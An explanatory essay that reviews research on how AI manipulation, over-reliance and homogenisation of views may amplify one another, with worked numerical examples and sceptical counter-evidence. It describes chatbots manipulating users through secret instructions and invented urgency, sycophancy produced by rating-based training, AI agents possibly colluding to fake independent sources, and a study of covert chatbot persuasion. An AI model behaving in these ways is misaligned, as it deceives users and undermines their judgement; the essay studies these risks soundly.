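# How AI manipulation, over-reliance and homogenisation combine to affect collective knowledge

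## The three effects and what it means for them to combine

Collective epistemics means how well a group forms accurate beliefs, keeps a useful range of views and corrects its errors. How well a jury, a scientific field or an electorate does this depends only partly on how clever its members are. Much also depends on whether they looked at different evidence, whether they copied one another and whether anyone was left to object.

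Nearly every such group now includes people who use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models produce fluent answers on almost any subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in daily life.

Researchers worry about three effects of AI. AI systems can change people's minds, sometimes by illegitimate means. People can rely on these systems more than they should. And because most users consult the same few models, their views and mistakes may become more alike. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, treat three closely related effects as a threat to humanity's ability to form accurate beliefs, and argue that they probably amplify one another. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*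 (2026) lists manipulation, cognitive atrophy and homogenisation as separate risks. The difference matters in practice because a society can deal with the harms one at a time if they merely add up, but if they amplify one another, neglecting one makes the others worse.

### Manipulation, over-reliance and homogenisation

Persuasion is any change of belief or attitude that a message or conversation causes. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to move his savings into a certain fund. If the chatbot sets out the fund's fees and record, and he weighs them and decides to move the money, it has persuaded him without manipulating him. It would be manipulating him if the fund's seller had secretly instructed it to push the fund, and it invented a deadline and played on his fear of missing out, even if the fund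 turned out to be a good one.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction. They argue that manipulation always does "process harm", because it subverts a person's reasoning, and may or may not also do "outcome harm". The distinction is easier to define than to measure. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, they counted the manipulative cues in a model's messages and separately recorded how much people's beliefs and choices changed. The frequency of these cues did not consistently predict the amount of change. The second measure also does not distinguish manipulation from good argument, so they named it persuasive efficacy. An experiment that records only changes in belief therefore measures persuasion and cannot show whether it was manipulative.

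Manipulation mainly damages accuracy, but it can also damage the capacity for correction if it leads people to distrust sources that would have shown them their mistakes. Persuasion is not necessarily harmful, because groups correct their errors through honest argument.

Reliance is the weight a person gives an AI's answer in forming a belief or making a decision, and over-reliance is giving it more weight than the AI's accuracy on the matter warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite the lawyers who filed a court brief without knowing that six of its citations, generated by a language model, were to cases that did not exist. They stress that over-reliance is something people do, whereas trust is something they feel, so a hurried user may rely on a system without trusting it much. The opposite failure, under-reliance,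 is rejecting good advice. Many studies measure both failures by counting how often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well on such measures without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Cognitive offloading is a related idea. It means handing a mental task to an outside aid, as when people let a computer remember their passwords. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) argues that people can offload beliefs too. In its example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries and is told Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer takes the suggestion and keeps shopping there, but might otherwise have chosen the cheaper Aldi.

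Over-reliance reduces accuracy immediately because errors go unchecked. More slowly, it also weakens people's ability to correct errors, since catching them takes skill and habit, which can both fade with disuse. Ibrahim and colleagues grant that nobody much regrets losing mental arithmetic to calculators, because calculators are accurate and the skill is narrow. But they argue that judgement and critical reasoning are broad skills, and that language models are not yet reliable enough to replace them.

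Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of views, ideas or errors across a population. If a few thousand school-leavers all ask the same chatbot to improve their university application essays, each essay may get better while the essays as a group become more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites a comparison in which model-written admissions essays varied less within social groups than human ones and leaned towards the style of affluent applicants. The paper describes the same narrowing in perspective and reasoning, and stresses that it moves towards the norms of the richer, English-speaking parts of the world rather than a neutral middle.

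Homogenisation affects knowledge more clearly when it makes errors alike than when it makes styles alike. Essays can share a style without containing any false beliefs. Correlated errors, which several people or models make together, are worse because averaging does not remove them and comparing answers does not reveal them. This kind of homogenisation therefore affects accuracy and the ability to correct errors, as well as variety.

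### How human text and ratings train the models

These effects run in both directions because developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, much of it written by people. A model starts as a network of adjustable connections, and the developer has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections to make the right continuation more likely. Over many rounds, the model learns the statistical patterns in what people write. Sourati and colleagues note that, as a side effect of favouring probable continuations, the model produces common phrasings and opinions more often than they appear in its training text, and rare ones less often.

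Developers then tune the model on human ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. Ordinary users can be the raters. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT included an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

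Chatbots' answers can feed back into later models by two routes. People who consult chatbots write emails, essays and web pages that repeat the chatbots' claims and phrasing, and later models learn from those pages. People also rate answers, and if earlier answers have shaped what they believe, their ratings will tend to favour more of the same. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) distinguishes this feedback loop from the better-known problem of model collapse, in which models degrade because they train on machine-made text. Developers can fight model collapse by filtering out synthetic text or keeping old archives, but neither remedy helps if people who write new text themselves have already taken their views from a model. The paper adds that convergence is not inevitable, because personalised systems, varied prompts, culturally different models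 and distrust of algorithms could all weaken it.

### What "amplify" means

Two effects interact when one changes the size of the other, so that together they do more or less than their sum. Let Y be some measure of harm. Write Y₁₁ for its value when both effects are present, Y₁₀ and Y₀₁ for its value when only one is, and Y₀₀ for its value when neither is. The interaction is then

Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

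which is how *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines it for two treatments on the additive scale. A result of zero means that the harms merely add up. A positive result means that they amplify each other, and a negative one that they partly cancel. On the multiplicative scale one looks instead at the ratio (Y₁₁ × Y₀₀) / (Y₁₀ × Y₀₁), and the neutral value is 1.

An effect can be the same across groups on the additive scale but differ on the ratio scale. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, gives an example in which one group averages 5 on some outcome without a treatment and 10 with it, while another averages 15 without it and 20 with it. The treatment adds 5 in both groups, so its effect is the same on the additive scale. But it doubles the outcome in the first group and raises it by a third in the second, so its effect differs on the ratio scale.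 *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of the scales. Saying that manipulation and over-reliance "interact" therefore conveys little unless the outcome and scale are specified. For policy, Bulbulia recommends the additive scale, which measures actual differences in outcomes.

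"Amplify" is also used more loosely to mean that one effect produces more of another. For instance, heavier reliance on a few models might cause homogenisation without changing how much harm a given degree of homogenisation does. That is a causal chain, or a feedback loop if the later effect also increases the earlier one. Testing for it requires measurements over time rather than a comparison of four conditions. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update gives a modest real example of interaction in the strict sense. The company wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may together have tipped the model into sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

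### A worked illustration

The classic demonstration of a crowd's accuracy is the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 analysis of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021) reports that the average guess was 1,197 pounds, and that a later check of Galton's notes found this to be the ox's true weight. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, the standard explanation assumes that individual errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and that individuals are right on average. These assumptions can fail if people use the same AI and so make similar errors, or if a manipulator pushes their estimates in one direction.

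The example that follows is an illustration with invented numbers. A thousand people each estimate some quantity. Person i has an own guess with error eᵢ; these errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. Everyone also consults the same AI, whose error u averages zero over many questions and has a standard deviation of 4. Each person gives the AI's answer a weight r, between 0 and 1, and the own guess the rest. The error of person i's final estimate is then

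(1 − r) eᵢ + r u

Squaring and averaging over many questions gives the mean squared error of a single person:

(1 − r)² × 100 + r² × 16

For the average of all thousand estimates, the independent errors largely cancel, which divides the first term by 1,000. The AI's error is the same in everyone's estimate, so it passes through the averaging whole:

(1 − r)² × 0.1 + r² × 16

With r = 0, the individual's error is 100 and the crowd's is 0.1. Raising r to 0.5 lowers the individual's error to 25 + 4 = 29 but raises the crowd's to 0.025 + 4, or about 4.0, so the group's estimate gets worse even though each member's estimate improves.

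| Weight on AI | Individual's squared error | Crowd's squared error | Added to the crowd's error if someone shifts one AI by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.14, one AI | 74 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, one AI | 29 | 4.0 | 6.25 |
| 0.86, one AI | 14 | 11.9 | 18.6 |
| 1, one AI | 16 | 16 | 25 |
| 0.5, four independent AIs, one per person | 29 | 1.0 | 0.39 |

The crowd's squared error always equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates around their own mean, an identity that Fiechter and Kornell credit to the social scientist Scott Page. At r = 0.5 that is 29 − 24.975 = 4.025. Reliance cut the average individual squared error by 71 points but cut the variance by about 75, so the crowd's error rose. Lower variance does not always make the crowd less accurate. When Fiechter and Kornell used correct feedback to train people to estimate the number of stars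 on a screen, the variance between people fell to about a quarter of what it had been, but the error that remained after averaging across people fell by more than nine tenths. The feedback had removed most of the error people shared, whereas relying on the same AI adds a new shared error.

Two studies suggest how realistic these weights are. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants made forecasts, saw advice and revised their forecasts. The advice consisted of preset numbers labelled "personal AI" or "enterprise AI". The fitted weight was 0.55 on the "personal AI" advice and 0.65 on the "enterprise AI" advice, but another way of calculating put both near 0.4. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) applied the same weighted-average rule as this example to an eight-month forecasting tournament,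 and found that people kept an average weight of 0.86 on their own beliefs, leaving 0.14 for the machine. The machine was a statistical model from before the chatbot era, and forecasters who saw it still varied less than those who did not. In this example, even a weight of 0.14 nearly quadruples the crowd's error, though from a very low base.

None of this requires over-reliance. To minimise their own error, a person should weight each source by its precision, which here means giving the AI a weight of r = 100/(100 + 16), or about 0.86. By that standard, someone who gives it 0.5 is relying on it too little. But the best weight for the crowd's average is about 0.006. This gap between the best weight for the individual and for the group is the core of what Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno discuss as monoculture, a term borrowed from earlier work on algorithms.

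If a manipulator shifts the AI's answer by 5, every final estimate moves by 5r and the crowd's squared error grows by (5r)², which is 0 at r = 0 and 6.25 at r = 0.5. Putting the four values into the formula gives 10.275 − 4.025 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 6.25, a positive interaction between reliance and manipulation. At r = 0.5, individuals are still far more accurate than without the AI, with a squared error of about 35 compared with 100.

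The choice of scale matters here too. Going from r = 0.5 to r = 1 quadruples what the manipulator adds to the crowd's error, from 6.25 to 25. But he multiplies that error by about 2.55 in the first case and 2.56 in the second, so there is almost no amplification in ratio terms. He has no effect on a third outcome, the variety of estimates, at any r, because he shifts everyone's estimate equally. This makes the error harder to correct, since people who compared their answers would see nothing wrong.

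Using several AIs instead of one can reduce both the crowd's shared error and a manipulator's effect on it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), on advice from panels of AIs, gives the usual reason why multiple advisers help: their random errors offset one another, provided that the advisers are independent. With four independent AIs, each serving a quarter of the people, the shared part of the crowd's error falls from 4 to 1. A manipulator who shifts one of the four by 5 moves the crowd's average by only 0.625 and adds 0.39 to its error, a sixteenth of what he added when there was one AI. The 250 people he has reached also differ from the rest by 2.5 on average, although honest disagreement among the AIs would partly hide this gap. These benefits depend on independence. If the four AIs' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the crowd's error would be about 2.5 instead of 1.0, and a manipulator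 who could shift all four would again add 6.25.

The example's most generous assumption is that people's errors are independent before they use AI, which makes the crowd almost perfectly accurate at the start. Real people read the same newspapers and have the same blind spots, so they share some errors. If their guesses also had a common error with a standard deviation above roughly 2.3, and the AI did not share it, then giving the AI's answer a weight of 0.5 would make the crowd more accurate.

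In this example, the thousand people also don't talk to one another. Studies conflict on whether such talk helps or hurts a crowd, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI advice as a new form of social influence, a single authoritative source that many people consult in private. The weight r is also fixed and the same for everyone, but Liu and Sinchaisri found that people differed. When participants had to type a short code to see the AI's advice, 20 of the 69 never obtained it in ten rounds. A person's r may also change over time, falling after they catch the AI in an error or rising as they get out of practice.

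Finally, the AI never trains on the crowd's estimates. A manipulator's shift of 5 moves those estimates by 2.5 when r = 0.5, and a model trained on them could start the next round already partly shifted.

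## The case that the three effects amplify one another

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang et al.) has thirty authors, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several researchers who run persuasion experiments. It describes three mechanisms by which AI can damage a society's knowledge: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops, either between people and AI systems or among AI systems alone. According to the paper, these loops already cause homogenisation by narrowing the stock of ideas that people and models draw on, and they may also cause fragmentation.

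They argue that manipulation, over-reliance and homogenisation "likely amplify one another", creating a compounding risk. They do not predict that collective knowledge will decline, and they think AI could improve it to an unprecedented degree, though this will not happen by default. They urge action before institutions lose the capacity to respond.

He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* that AI affects ideas as a producer, mediator and receiver of information, and that some of its influence enters unnoticed while developers are building the systems. They also argue that social dynamics could amplify this hidden influence until it becomes dangerous, though early intervention might reverse it.

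An imaginary case shows how the effects could amplify one another. Most people in a town ask the same assistant about a planned waste incinerator. They stop reading the planning documents, so they don't notice when its answer is slanted. People make similar arguments at public meetings, and nobody raises the objection that would have exposed the slant. Because the assistant is agreeable, people ask it about more topics. The local newspaper loses its readers and closes, which leaves the town with no other source to consult. Researchers have asserted every one of these steps, but the support they cite ranges from experiments to analogies with older media.

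### Reliance weakens scrutiny

People who let an AI work out an answer see less of the evidence behind it, so they are less able to notice if it is slanted. If this is right, reliance and persuasion interact in the strict sense that the same message persuades a reliant person more than a careful one.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the problem to the form of the answer. People normally check claims against evidence, run into counterexamples and revise their views. When they receive a finished answer that shows no doubt or conflict, they can only accept or reject it, even if it is accurate. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, proposes that the training that makes chatbots useful may also give them traits that bypass people's usual vigilance. Both arguments are conceptual.

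*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who outsource their opinions may become less able to reason independently, and it finds the persuasiveness of language models even more troubling. It cites Gerlich, among others, on the first point and Bai and colleagues on the second. Neither citation shows that people who outsource their opinions become easier to persuade. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of human-like design in AI, Gerlich found that frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. That correlation would also appear if weaker critical thinkers used AI more.

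Guingrich and colleagues describe in more detail how scrutiny lapses. In belief offloading, as they define it, a person adopts a belief at least partly because of what an AI told her, reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so later and in other settings. Suppose she asks a chatbot to help her word a message to her partner about something he did, and it also remarks that he was inconsiderate. She starts an argument because of that remark, and from then on she takes it for granted that he doesn't respect her. If the chatbot had only supplied the wording, she would have offloaded a task, not a belief. Guingrich and colleagues contrast belief offloading with delegation, in which a person has the AI collect arguments but decides for herself what to believe.

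Some beliefs that people offload to AI do more damage than others. Someone who takes an AI's word for which news sources are reliable may go on to accept whatever those sources report, so one unexamined answer can lead to many unexamined beliefs. A manipulator would therefore gain most by targeting beliefs about whom to trust. Guingrich and colleagues base this idea of a cascade on a psychological model in which beliefs form a network and a change in one shifts those connected to it. They do not test the idea on people who use AI.

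*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on scrutiny, in which 3,132 participants faced difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. When AI was available, hardly anyone declined, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. Participants answered more questions than people without AI but were right only about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, participants followed the advice less and declined more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

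People are evidently less careful when they have access to an answer, and higher stakes restore only part of that care. But the experiments compared having AI with not having it, rather than habitual users with occasional ones, and the wrong answers were not meant to manipulate anyone. Experiments on trust come closer to testing whether reliance makes people easier to persuade.

### Shared reliance narrows views

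*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from the University of Toronto, describes seven ways AI could weaken democratic institutions. The first is belief homogenisation. Bengio is also an author of this paper, and *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* and *AI Epistemic Risks* share two authors, so the agreement among the three papers is less independent than it looks.

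The narrowing begins in training, where developers reward answers that seem helpful and safe, which makes unusual answers rarer. A newer method, which rewards models for reaching answers that a computer can check, makes their reasoning more consistent but reduces the variety of valid routes they take. People then use these models to summarise issues, draft arguments and, increasingly, decide what they think, which carries the models' tendencies into public debate.

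Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not expect AI to convert whole populations to one ideology. They reason from research on the news media, which seldom change minds directly but have more influence over which issues people attend to and what they see as the problem. By analogy, people in the imaginary town might stay divided over the incinerator but all argue about its cost and never its smoke. Where they did agree, it might be because of the assistant's leanings rather than shared evidence.

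Two of the experiments the paper cites support parts of this link. Padmakumar and He found that language models' outputs varied less in their ideas than human writing, even though the models could imitate many styles. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model moved their own stated views towards the model's. The step from individual writers to a whole public still depends on the analogy with the media.

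Guingrich and colleagues argue that the effect could spread even if most people never offload their beliefs, because those who do will influence their friends and acquaintances. They cite an experiment on social contagion in isolated villages and a study of how emotion regulation spreads through groups. The second study suggests that less than half of a population can be enough to shift the rest. Neither study concerned beliefs that people had taken from an AI, and Guingrich and colleagues say the size and direction of any resulting monoculture "remain empirical questions".

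Methods of inquiry could converge, as well as opinions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, considers a future in which most people rely on AI agents trained on overlapping data for similar goals. These agents might all favour the same ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing evidence. That would be more serious than a shared opinion about one incinerator, because a shared flaw in method would produce the same mistake on every new question.

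One objection is that companies will want their models to be original, since scientific discovery requires it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that this pressure exists but think it is weak in government, law, finance and healthcare, where institutions often prefer cautious, consistent language.

The same paper also describes an opposing tendency, which is a harder problem for the case. An assistant that remembers its users and adapts to them may confirm whatever they already believe. People's convictions could then diverge even as their arguments sounded more alike. The two tendencies may be compatible, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say, but they have different consequences for manipulation. In a divided public, some people still have a motive to attack the other side's false claims.

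### Fewer dissenters remain to expose manipulation

People often catch a manipulative claim because someone among them has different information or starts from a different view. If homogenisation removes that difference, the same manipulation does more harm, which is again an interaction in the strict sense. In the earlier worked illustration, a manipulator who shifted everyone's estimate equally left no disagreement for anyone to notice.

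Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare AI with the press. When a newspaper prints something false, its competitors can point this out to the same public. Conversations with an AI are private, so people have no common forum in which to discover that it has been giving them all the same slant. In one of the paper's examples, automated phone calls in January 2024 used a synthetic version of President Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire voters to "save their vote" for November. The calls reached an estimated 25,000 people, and investigators in several states began tracing them. If chatbots had given the same advice in 25,000 private conversations, in different words each time, there would have been no single recording to pass to the authorities.

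AI agents could also fake the agreement that people look for when they check a claim. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* raises the possibility of agents colluding to produce content that seems to come from several independent sources. A careful reader who looked for a second source for a false claim would then find one and become more confident in the claim.

The support for this link comes mostly from political theory, especially Hélène Landemore's argument that groups with diverse views can outperform experts. That is a reason to value diversity, but it does not measure how many manipulations a less diverse public would miss. The case for the link also combines two separate conditions: how varied people's opinions are, and whether outsiders can see what a chatbot tells people. A public with very varied opinions might miss a slant that appeared only in private chats, and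 a uniform public might spot it if outsiders could inspect the chatbot's answers. Publishing samples of those answers would make a slant easier to detect without making opinions more varied.

It is also unclear how much variety a society needs to detect manipulation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each independent point of view has a 1 per cent chance of leading someone to notice a given manipulation. The chance that somebody notices is over 99.9 per cent with 1,000 points of view, and still above 99 per cent with 500. It falls to 63 per cent with 100 and about 10 per cent with 10. On these assumptions, a moderate loss of variety barely affects detection, but a severe loss makes it unlikely. Exposing the manipulation also requires others to listen to whoever has noticed it.

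### Agreeable systems invite more reliance

The links described so far run mainly from reliance to its consequences. For the effects to form a loop, something must also lead back to reliance. The usual suggestion is that people return to systems that persuade or please them.

Most conversations have no agreed right answer to train a model against. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that training on human ratings therefore rewards what users find helpful, which encourages sycophancy. Long-term memory adds to the problem because the assistant's answers shape what a user believes and says, and the assistant then adapts to what the user says. The two can settle into agreement without any new evidence, and correcting the user would mean working against a long history of conversations.

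The paper gives three conditions for this to become a problem for society: assistants must replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, people must widely adopt memory and personalisation, and companies must have more to gain from keeping users than from correcting them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* gives a reason to expect the third condition to hold. Users may find an assistant that raises minority views irrelevant or pedantic, so a company whose income depends on keeping users has a motive to leave those views out.

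The main real-world case is OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update to ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew it, which suggests that companies can act against sycophancy when they notice it. The incident does not show whether flattery leads people to rely on a chatbot more. Guingrich and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to act on a language model's suggestions than on those of another person, even an expert, but a preference for AI advice could have many causes besides flattery. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that a causal contribution from human-like design to lasting cognitive offloading "has not yet been established", and calls for controlled and long-term studies.

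### Human alternatives wither

Reliance could also sustain itself by removing the alternatives. People who no longer practise a skill become worse at it, and institutions that lose their audience may close. People would then have to rely on AI, whatever they thought of it.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* describes one route to this state. As AI agents produce more information, and more complex information, people may become unable to check it themselves and need other AI systems to sort it for them. In the extreme case, humans can no longer understand whole fields of knowledge and must trust the agents' accounts of them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect machine-written posts to make people in online forums less sure that they are talking to other humans, which would discourage arguments from which both sides might learn. The end point of this path is knowledge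 collapse, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

The evidence of decline is strongest for individual skills. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) review the case of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. For three months, these doctors had an AI tool for a random selection of their cases. They found growths in 22.4 per cent of the cases without the tool, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Cash and colleagues interpret this as a sign of skill decay, though other changes at the clinics over the same period could also explain the drop. They also think basic cognitive abilities may decline less, because these appear "stubbornly resistant" to substantial change.

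That caution limits the argument less than it might seem, because amplification doesn't require people to become less intelligent, only to lose the particular skills they would use to check the AI. They might also lose the inclination to check it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents its results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose control of their societies step by step as they hand functions over to AI. It also acknowledges that there is little evidence on how such slow risks unfold.

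None of this shows that newspapers, libraries or universities will disappear. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* treats their decline as preventable and recommends investing in journalists, librarians, editors and academics. It also proposes "knowledge sanctuaries", where libraries and universities would protect collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have checked.

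### How strong the loop would have to be

Fewer alternatives mean more reliance, which completes the circle. How much difference a circle like this makes depends on its strength. Suppose that reliance rises by one unit, and that the consequences of this rise eventually bring about a further rise of g units. That produces another g², and so on. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

as long as g is less than 1. If g is 0.2, the loop adds a quarter to the original rise. If g is 0.9, it multiplies the rise by ten. If g is 1 or more, reliance goes on rising until something outside the loop stops it.

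The strength of a loop, g, is the product of the strengths of its links. If each of four links passes on half of what it receives, g is about 0.06 and the loop adds less than 7 per cent. People who hold this view could therefore be right about every link even if the overall effect is small. But several loops can run side by side, and their strengths then add together. The extreme outcome is lock-in, and a theorem about people and an AI that learn from each other gives conditions for it.

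Nobody can yet reliably estimate g for a real society. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* points out that the loss of skills may take years to appear, that measuring the health of collective knowledge is an unsolved problem, and that AI changes so fast that a long study may be out of date by the time it ends. The same arithmetic applies to improvements, and the forum essay *AI for epistemics* argues that feedback loops could push a society towards much better ways of finding out what is true.

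### From worse reasoning to catastrophe

A decline in collective knowledge would be bad in itself, but the people who call it a catastrophic risk mostly worry that a society that reasons worse will handle its other dangers worse, whether these are pandemics, wars or advanced AI. Yang and colleagues say, more cautiously, that humanity's ability to deal with "AI and non-AI risks alike" may depend on how resilient its institutions are.

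*Expert Assessment* (2025) applies the argument to environmental problems such as climate change, where disinformation that AI helps to create and target can undermine the shared picture of reality people need in order to act together. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider AI itself the most important danger in this context. Making a model safe requires institutions that decide what "safe" means and hold developers to it, and AI might erode the public consensus and enforcement those institutions depend on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that many small decisions, each of them sensible, might together lead to gradual disempowerment and perhaps to catastrophe.

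A small increase in each of many risks can add up to a large one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a society faces ten independent dangers over a century, with a 2 per cent chance of mishandling each disastrously. Its chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If worse reasoning raises each chance to 3 per cent, the total becomes about 26 per cent. If it raises only three of the ten, the total is about 21 per cent, so the size of the increase depends a good deal on whether worse reasoning affects every danger, as the argument claims.

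There are reasons to doubt that word. Governments often understand a danger well and still fail to act, because action is expensive or powerful groups oppose it, and in those cases better public knowledge might change little. Specialists handle some dangers mostly on their own, and they may keep their skills and their own sources of data even if the wider public becomes less well informed. AI could also reduce certain dangers directly. For example, it might help a society develop vaccines much faster even if public debate about medicine got worse, though the net effect would depend on whether enough people agreed to take them.

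The argument also assumes that the decline lasts long enough to coincide with a serious danger. *Project ideas*, another forum post, suggests that it might, because if things get bad enough, people may lack the judgement to recognise better ways of forming beliefs and so stick with the ones they have. The post says this is especially likely in ethics and other parts of philosophy, where few objective standards show people that they have gone wrong. He et al. are more hopeful that the damage can be reversed if somebody intervenes early. Much may depend on how quickly mistakes have visible consequences. If a town wrongly believes that its bridge is safe, people will learn otherwise when the bridge starts to crack, and they can then repair it and ask who misled them. The warning signs of climate change are slower and less obvious, and a danger that strikes only once may come without any.

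## The case that the effects stay small, and the case that they can be made to help

The amplification argument depends on multiplying several links together, so it loses most of its force if any one of them is close to zero. Some researchers think persuasion is such a link, or that the three effects weaken each other. Others accept that AI changes people's beliefs a good deal, but argue that it could leave a society better informed. These two positions cannot both be entirely right, because chatbots that hardly change people's beliefs could do little to correct them.

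### Weak effects that get in each other's way

The best-known sceptics are Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, Sacha Altay, a psychologist at the University of Zurich, and Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist in Paris. Mercier set out the underlying theory in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, describe it as "open vigilance". The theory holds that people accept new information when it comes with sound arguments or from a source they trust, but they also judge whether the claim is plausible and the source credible, and they are slowest to give up their deepest beliefs. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, applied similar reasoning to generative AI and judged the fears about it overblown. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, extended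 the argument to elections and concluded that the predicted effects of AI on the 2024 elections had not appeared, and that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered far more.

Simon and Altay argue that when people meet a claim that conflicts with their beliefs, they usually move only a little towards it. They cite a review covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, in which people were good at recognising false news and erred mainly by doubting true news.

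This resistance grows when people have a reason to be suspicious of the AI. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a belief about economic policy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some of them first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, and the strongest version of this warning cut the conversation's persuasive effect by 28 per cent. The transcripts suggest that warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back.

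Disclosing that a chatbot is trying to persuade also makes it less persuasive, according to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), whereas only labelling the text as AI-written does little. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, report that a brief lesson helps too. But nearly three quarters of the effect remained after the strongest warning DiGiuseppe and Robison tested, and a real manipulator would not give one. Suspicion also makes people resist accurate claims. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot argued for the expert view, and the warning made people more likely to keep their misconceptions.

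Much of the sceptics' evidence is older than today's chatbots. Mercier's book came out two years before ChatGPT, and many of the findings that Simon and Altay rely on concern one-way messages, which cannot answer objections as a chatbot can. They cite a review of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. They also cite an eight-month campaign that showed more than 1.7 million voters an average of 754 advertisements each and had little effect on them.

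Altay has acknowledged the difference. He said the effects in two large studies of persuasive chatbots were "much bigger" than those of classic campaigns and closer to those of experts talking with people one on one, in remarks reproduced by Brewminate. Simon titled a September 2026 article *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Their argument about the difficulty of reaching people has held up best: people have limited attention, and few choose to use it arguing about politics with a machine.

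Simon pointed out in an earlier opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, that researchers had paid participants to talk to the chatbots, so the effects might not carry over to ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built their own chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The rest used an unmodified chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. That single conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as the eight weeks of covert argument.

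Few of the covert arguments reached participants. The researchers had chosen basic income because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money, and when it came up too rarely they added suggested questions and an economic news story to the home page. Even so, the chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. Rarity cannot fully explain the result, because participants whose habits offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no more. Passing mentions probably have much less effect than sustained arguments.

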